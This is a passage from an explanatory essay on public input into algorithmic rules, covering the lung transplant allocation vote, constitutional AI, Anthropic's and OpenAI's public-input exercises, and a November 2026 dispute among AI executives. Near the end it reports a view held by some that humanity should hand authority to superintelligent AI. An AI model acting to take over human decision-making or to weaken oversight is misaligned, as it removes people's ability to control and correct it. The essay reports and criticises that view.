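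Critics could make all these objections because the weights were public. They knew the exact size of each cut and could work out who would lose. Nobody outside Michigan's benefits agency could have done that for a change in its fraud threshold. Publication did not stop a board from overruling its experts in one afternoon, but it left a record of who voted for what and on what evidence.

### Still undecided

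The emergency policy expires 12 months after it took effect unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it. The Lung Transplant Foundation tells supporters in *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* that the board will have to vote again to make the policy permanent. The lung score was not on the agenda for the board's meeting on 20 August (OPTN, 2026). There seem to be no reports of a final decision by early December 2026, so the new weights remain in force and will lapse in the first half of 2027 if the board does nothing.

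The expiry date is a useful safeguard, because it puts the burden on those who want to keep the policy. But the board may lack good evidence when it votes. In June a board member asked for a dashboard showing out-of-sequence offers by organ, partly to judge the lung change, and HRSA replied that it was still developing one, according to OPTN (2026). HRSA has also proposed a rule to strengthen its oversight of the network, according to AST (2026), a July newsletter from the American Society of Transplantation. The proposal could give the federal government more control over the doctors and hospitals that write the rules, and so move the system further from the self-government that Weimer described.

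Reform of the kidney score has stalled. The kidney committee had planned to use the 2022 exercise to prepare proposals for public comment in 2023. By November 2025 the network had paused work on composite scores for organs other than lungs, and board members discussed the lung vote partly as a step towards restarting that work. It does not seem to have resumed. Nearly five years after 431 people compared urgency with proximity, no composite score has replaced the 2014 kidney rules, though the network redrew their geographic boundaries in 2021.

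## Public input into the written rules of language models

Patients could criticize the new lung weights because there were only six and anyone could look them up. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, none of which represents a value that people could vote on. But people can read the rules that the developer trains the model to follow. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls the one for ChatGPT the Model Spec. Both companies have asked members of the public what such rules should contain.

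### How a document shapes a model

Anthropic introduced its constitutional AI method in 2022. Suppose a user asks which party to vote for. The model drafts two answers, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a written principle, such as a preference for balanced information. Training on many thousands of these choices makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer the judge prefers. Developers had previously relied mostly on paid workers to pick the better answer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles much more easily than those workers' choices.

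Anthropic's constitution now has a larger role. Claude uses it to write practice conversations, compose answers that fit the text and rank possible answers, according to *Claude's new constitution* (2026). All of this material can help train later versions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI uses the Model Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance.

Amanda Askell, a lead author of Claude's constitution, told Lawfare that without published rules, people who see a model behave badly can't know whether its developer intended it. Published rules also let critics object to a particular passage or to the people who wrote it. Few people could have named the engineers who set the cost function in Michigan's fraud software, but Sibarium (2026) objected to the ethicists behind Claude's constitution in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, an article in the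 conservative Washington Free Beacon.

Even published rules may be hard for citizens to read. Claude's constitution is 84 pages long, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* explains that Claude is its main audience, so the company put precision ahead of accessibility. It consists mostly of broad standards rather than clear-cut rules, according to an analysis featured in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Critics will find it harder to show that a model lacked good judgment than that it broke a specific rule, such as a ban on naming a favourite party. The document also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it.

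Changing a written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, so people who win a change still need somebody to test the model. Models learn largely from examples, so they may misjudge situations that their training didn't cover, and two principles can conflict. Anthropic accepts that Claude's outputs might not always conform to its constitution. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models followed the Model Spec much better than its best system of the previous May, but still had significant room for improvement. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how far a model follows any specific principle in its constitution. In its own tests, models followed prohibitions fairly well but did worse with principles that described what they should do.

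### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, asked Americans to write a constitution for a language model. They recruited about 1,000 adults who roughly matched the country in age, gender, income and region, but they screened for people with some familiarity with AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and agree with, disagree with or pass on those of others. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. That is an average of a few dozen votes each, so most people judged only a small part of the list.

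The organisers removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, duplicated or technically infeasible. They kept the remaining statements that had strong support across the groups Polis had found among the voters. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between answers. One of the resulting principles favours the answer that is most accessible to people with disabilities. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that four people converted the statements into principles together.

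About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic was already using. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility, and its principles more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. However, the models in *C3AI* later followed principles that encourage behaviour less well than principles that discourage it.

Anthropic trained one research model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability. When a user raised a contentious topic, it tended to reframe the matter positively, while the other model tended to refuse. These results show that ordinary people's rules can produce a usable chatbot, but not that the model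 followed each rule.

The research model was never a product, but *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one of the public's clauses, which encouraged respect for disability rights, to train a model it released.

### OpenAI's survey in 2025

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers rather than write rules. Roughly a third lived in the United States. All had to read English, but they could explain their views in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the right behaviour is a matter of opinion. For every prompt, they ranked four answers, gave their reasons, and scored the answers against criteria, some of which they wrote themselves.

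OpenAI compared people's rankings of answers with those of an AI model that ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, so participants did not have to read the document. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Four answers form six pairs, so if OpenAI counted pairs, the typical participant disagreed with the Spec on slightly more than one of the six, compared with an average of three for a random ranking. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

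The company tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a model looked for patterns, proposed new wording and kept the proposals that brought the Spec closer to people's rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, such as what people would want when a user hints at suicide without mentioning it, but no researcher could read the responses of a million people this way.

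Proposals then went to internal review. OpenAI adopted a change on political content for broad audiences, refused one on political content tailored to particular people, and deferred one on erotica, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI explained that participants had judged one conversation at a time. Someone who sees a single tailored message has little reason to think about a campaign that sends a million of them. The experiments in which AI out-persuaded elite debaters give some support to the concern about such campaigns, so the refusal may well have been right. But OpenAI never asked participants whether they would still want the change after hearing the objection. It also didn't show them its final wording of the adopted changes, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant.

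### The companies' rules in 2026

Neither company seems to have repeated its exercise in 2026. When Anthropic replaced Claude's constitution that January, it relied on staff and invited reviewers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five authors, credits "several Claude models", and thanks colleagues and external reviewers.

For its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many hoped for more time outside work. Users are not a representative sample of the public, since people who avoid chatbots may have the strongest objections to them. A developer also can't work out from a wish for more free time how a chatbot should answer a question about abortion.

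OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment. Some outsiders would accept less than a public vote. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi suggested that Anthropic promise to consult its employee Askell and the latest Claude Opus model before any change, and to announce publicly if it overrode either. The public would learn of such disagreements, but Anthropic would not have promised to consult anyone outside the company.

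### What the totals hide

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the 2023 process as a kind of majority rule, which is roughly right, but the way the organisers chose statements protected some minorities more than a simple count would. Polis sorts people into groups by how they vote, then scores each statement by multiplying together the proportions of each group that agree, with a small correction for low numbers of votes.

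| | Group of 900 | Group of 100 | Everyone | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 95% agree | 30% agree | 88.5% agree | 0.29 |
| Statement Y | 75% agree | 75% agree | 75% agree | 0.56 |

A simple count ranks X first, while the Polis score ranks Y first because the smaller group objects to X. But the Polis score only protects a minority whose members vote alike on enough subjects to form a group. If 50 deaf people, 45 in the large group and 5 in the small one, all reject a statement that everybody else supports, agreement is still 95% in both groups. The score is 0.90 and the statement passes easily, even though the deaf people might be the only ones who know why it is a bad idea.

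Rules chosen by consensus also leave out the issues people disagree about most. Participants in 2023 split over a statement that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and over the opposite statement, so neither entered the constitution. The model still has to respond when a user asks about compulsory vaccination, which involves that conflict. If the rules don't cover it, the answer depends on the training data and the developer's other choices, which the public didn't vote on.

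OpenAI's 80% agreement figure could hide a similar split. It could mean that everyone disagrees with the Spec on a fifth of comparisons, or that 60% of people agree with it on every comparison while the other 40% agree only half the time, no more often than chance. OpenAI acknowledges that disagreements among participants matter and may reveal cultural divides, but it concentrated on shared preferences. It released the data, so other researchers can look for the divides.

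Both exercises limited what participants could address. OpenAI chose the prompts in its exercise. In the 2023 exercise, people could write their own statements, but only about how a chatbot should behave. According to an article from the Berlin journalism centre Publix, debates on AI tend to neglect who funds the research, who owns the data and who decides what counts as progress. Neither exercise gave people a way to oppose building a more powerful model or to object to an army using it. Snohomish County's assembly ran into the same problem when some members wanted to discuss data centres.

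### Advice and binding decisions

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale that measures how much power a company or government has given away. They modelled it on the levels of automation in self-driving cars, with the company in place of the human driver. Each level adds a role for a democratic process, such as an election, an assembly or a large online consultation.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Example: rules on persuasion by AI |
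|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules |
| 1 | Informs the company | It makes recommendations, which the company interprets |
| 2 | Specifies a decision | Its rules take effect unless the company vetoes or amends them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Binds the company | Its rules take effect if they are feasible |
| 4 | Starts automatically | Every new model triggers a binding process |
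| 5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes |

They say that Collective Constitutional AI arguably moved Anthropic from level 0 to level 1, because the public's principles informed the company's work on its models. Anthropic would have reached level 2 if it had decided in advance how to merge, reword, and accept or reject those principles. OpenAI's survey came out too late for them to rate, but it fits level 1, because the company chose the subject and could interpret the results as it liked. Meta's Community Forums, which gather a representative group to discuss the company's AI products, are also at level 1.

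Meta has gone further with its Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who review its decisions to remove or keep posts. The board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, which puts them at level 4, though its policy advice is only at level 1. But Meta didn't design the board to represent the public, so it gave up a good deal of power without giving it to citizens.

Critics say that input is not control because, at Level 1, the company decides when to consult, whom to invite, what to ask and what the answers mean. The company is the principal and the public advises it, whereas in the delegation model citizens were the principal and the expert advised them. The company may learn a lot, but participants can't do anything if it ignores them. OpenAI explained what its reviewers had weighed but, unlike the transplant network, didn't publish a record of who had voted for what.

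The companies have reasons for keeping the final say. About 1,000 people spent a short time on isolated examples, and OpenAI admits that they didn't weigh, for instance, erotica against children's safety. A court would hold the company responsible for a harmful rule, not the people who voted for it. OpenAI argues that no single set of rules will suit everyone, so it lets users adjust how its models behave. That helps with tone and style, but it can't settle rules that protect other people, such as a rule against tailored propaganda, because the user who wants the propaganda isn't the person it would harm.

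Ovadya and colleagues agree that a higher level isn't always better, since a company could bind itself to a badly informed decision. They would first check whether participants were representative and well informed, whether the company could legally commit itself, and whether outsiders were watching. Some of them work for Meta or for organisations that run public consultations, and so have an interest in the idea's success. But their scale makes it harder for either to exaggerate, because people can ask a company that announces "democratic input" which level it means.

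### Himmelreich's case against more participation

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. Three of the paper's five objections apply directly to these exercises. Participation takes time and money, so people with little of either will have less influence, which can create new injustices. It also duplicates the work of legislatures, agencies and courts, which already make collective decisions and answer to voters. And participants may not notice or care about some moral problems. Himmelreich would rather make the existing agencies more democratic.

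The two companies' exercises lend some support to the worry about injustice. One screened for familiarity with AI and the other required people to read English, so both excluded some of the people who would find it hardest to contest a system later. The evidence about the burden on participants is less clear. Ranking 20 sets of answers takes far less time than attending an assembly for three weekends, but it gives people no chance to question an expert or hear from someone who would be harmed.

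In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight initially plausible arguments against democratizing AI that they consider misconceptions. Ovadya and colleagues respond specifically to the charge of duplication. They argue that governments regulate slowly, that some are undemocratic, and that AI companies operate across borders. They add that developers know more about their systems and can change them faster than a legislature can pass a law.

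Himmelreich's argument is most persuasive for AI in public services. If a benefits office uses a chatbot, a legislature can limit its error rate, and the vendor has little need to hold its own consultation. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that answers political questions for hundreds of millions of people. Many voters would be alarmed if their government dictated those answers, and a parliament in one country can't represent users in another. Existing institutions leave a gap here, and a survey that the company can ignore doesn't fill it. Such a survey could do harm if legislators took it as a reason not to act.

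Ovadya and colleagues suggest reserving democratic processes for decisions that affect third parties, are hard to opt out of, and matter enough to justify the expense. By that test, rules on mass persuasion would qualify, but users could choose a chatbot's tone themselves.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued over the broader question of how much people should ever leave to AI. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical.

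Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed to Amodei's public support for human control and said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

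Rival executives had been objecting to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it.

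Amodei replied on the day the article appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were more efficient. He also distinguished governing from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He had mixed views on automating tasks, and thought that using AI to build its successors might need limits. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report, and the Straits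 Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Amodei took a similar position, using the same words about letting AI govern. But governing is hard to separate from completing a task in practice. Software can decide a benefit claim from start to finish, and deciding it is also an exercise of state power over the claimant. Even a self-driving car needs a setting for how much delay to accept to protect pedestrians.

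The term "human control" also doesn't specify which humans have control. A chatbot that always obeys its developer's managers is under human control, though voters have no say in its rules. Amodei appealed to democratic processes, and Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that powerful AI should have international oversight. Neither seems to have offered the public a binding vote on his own company's rules.
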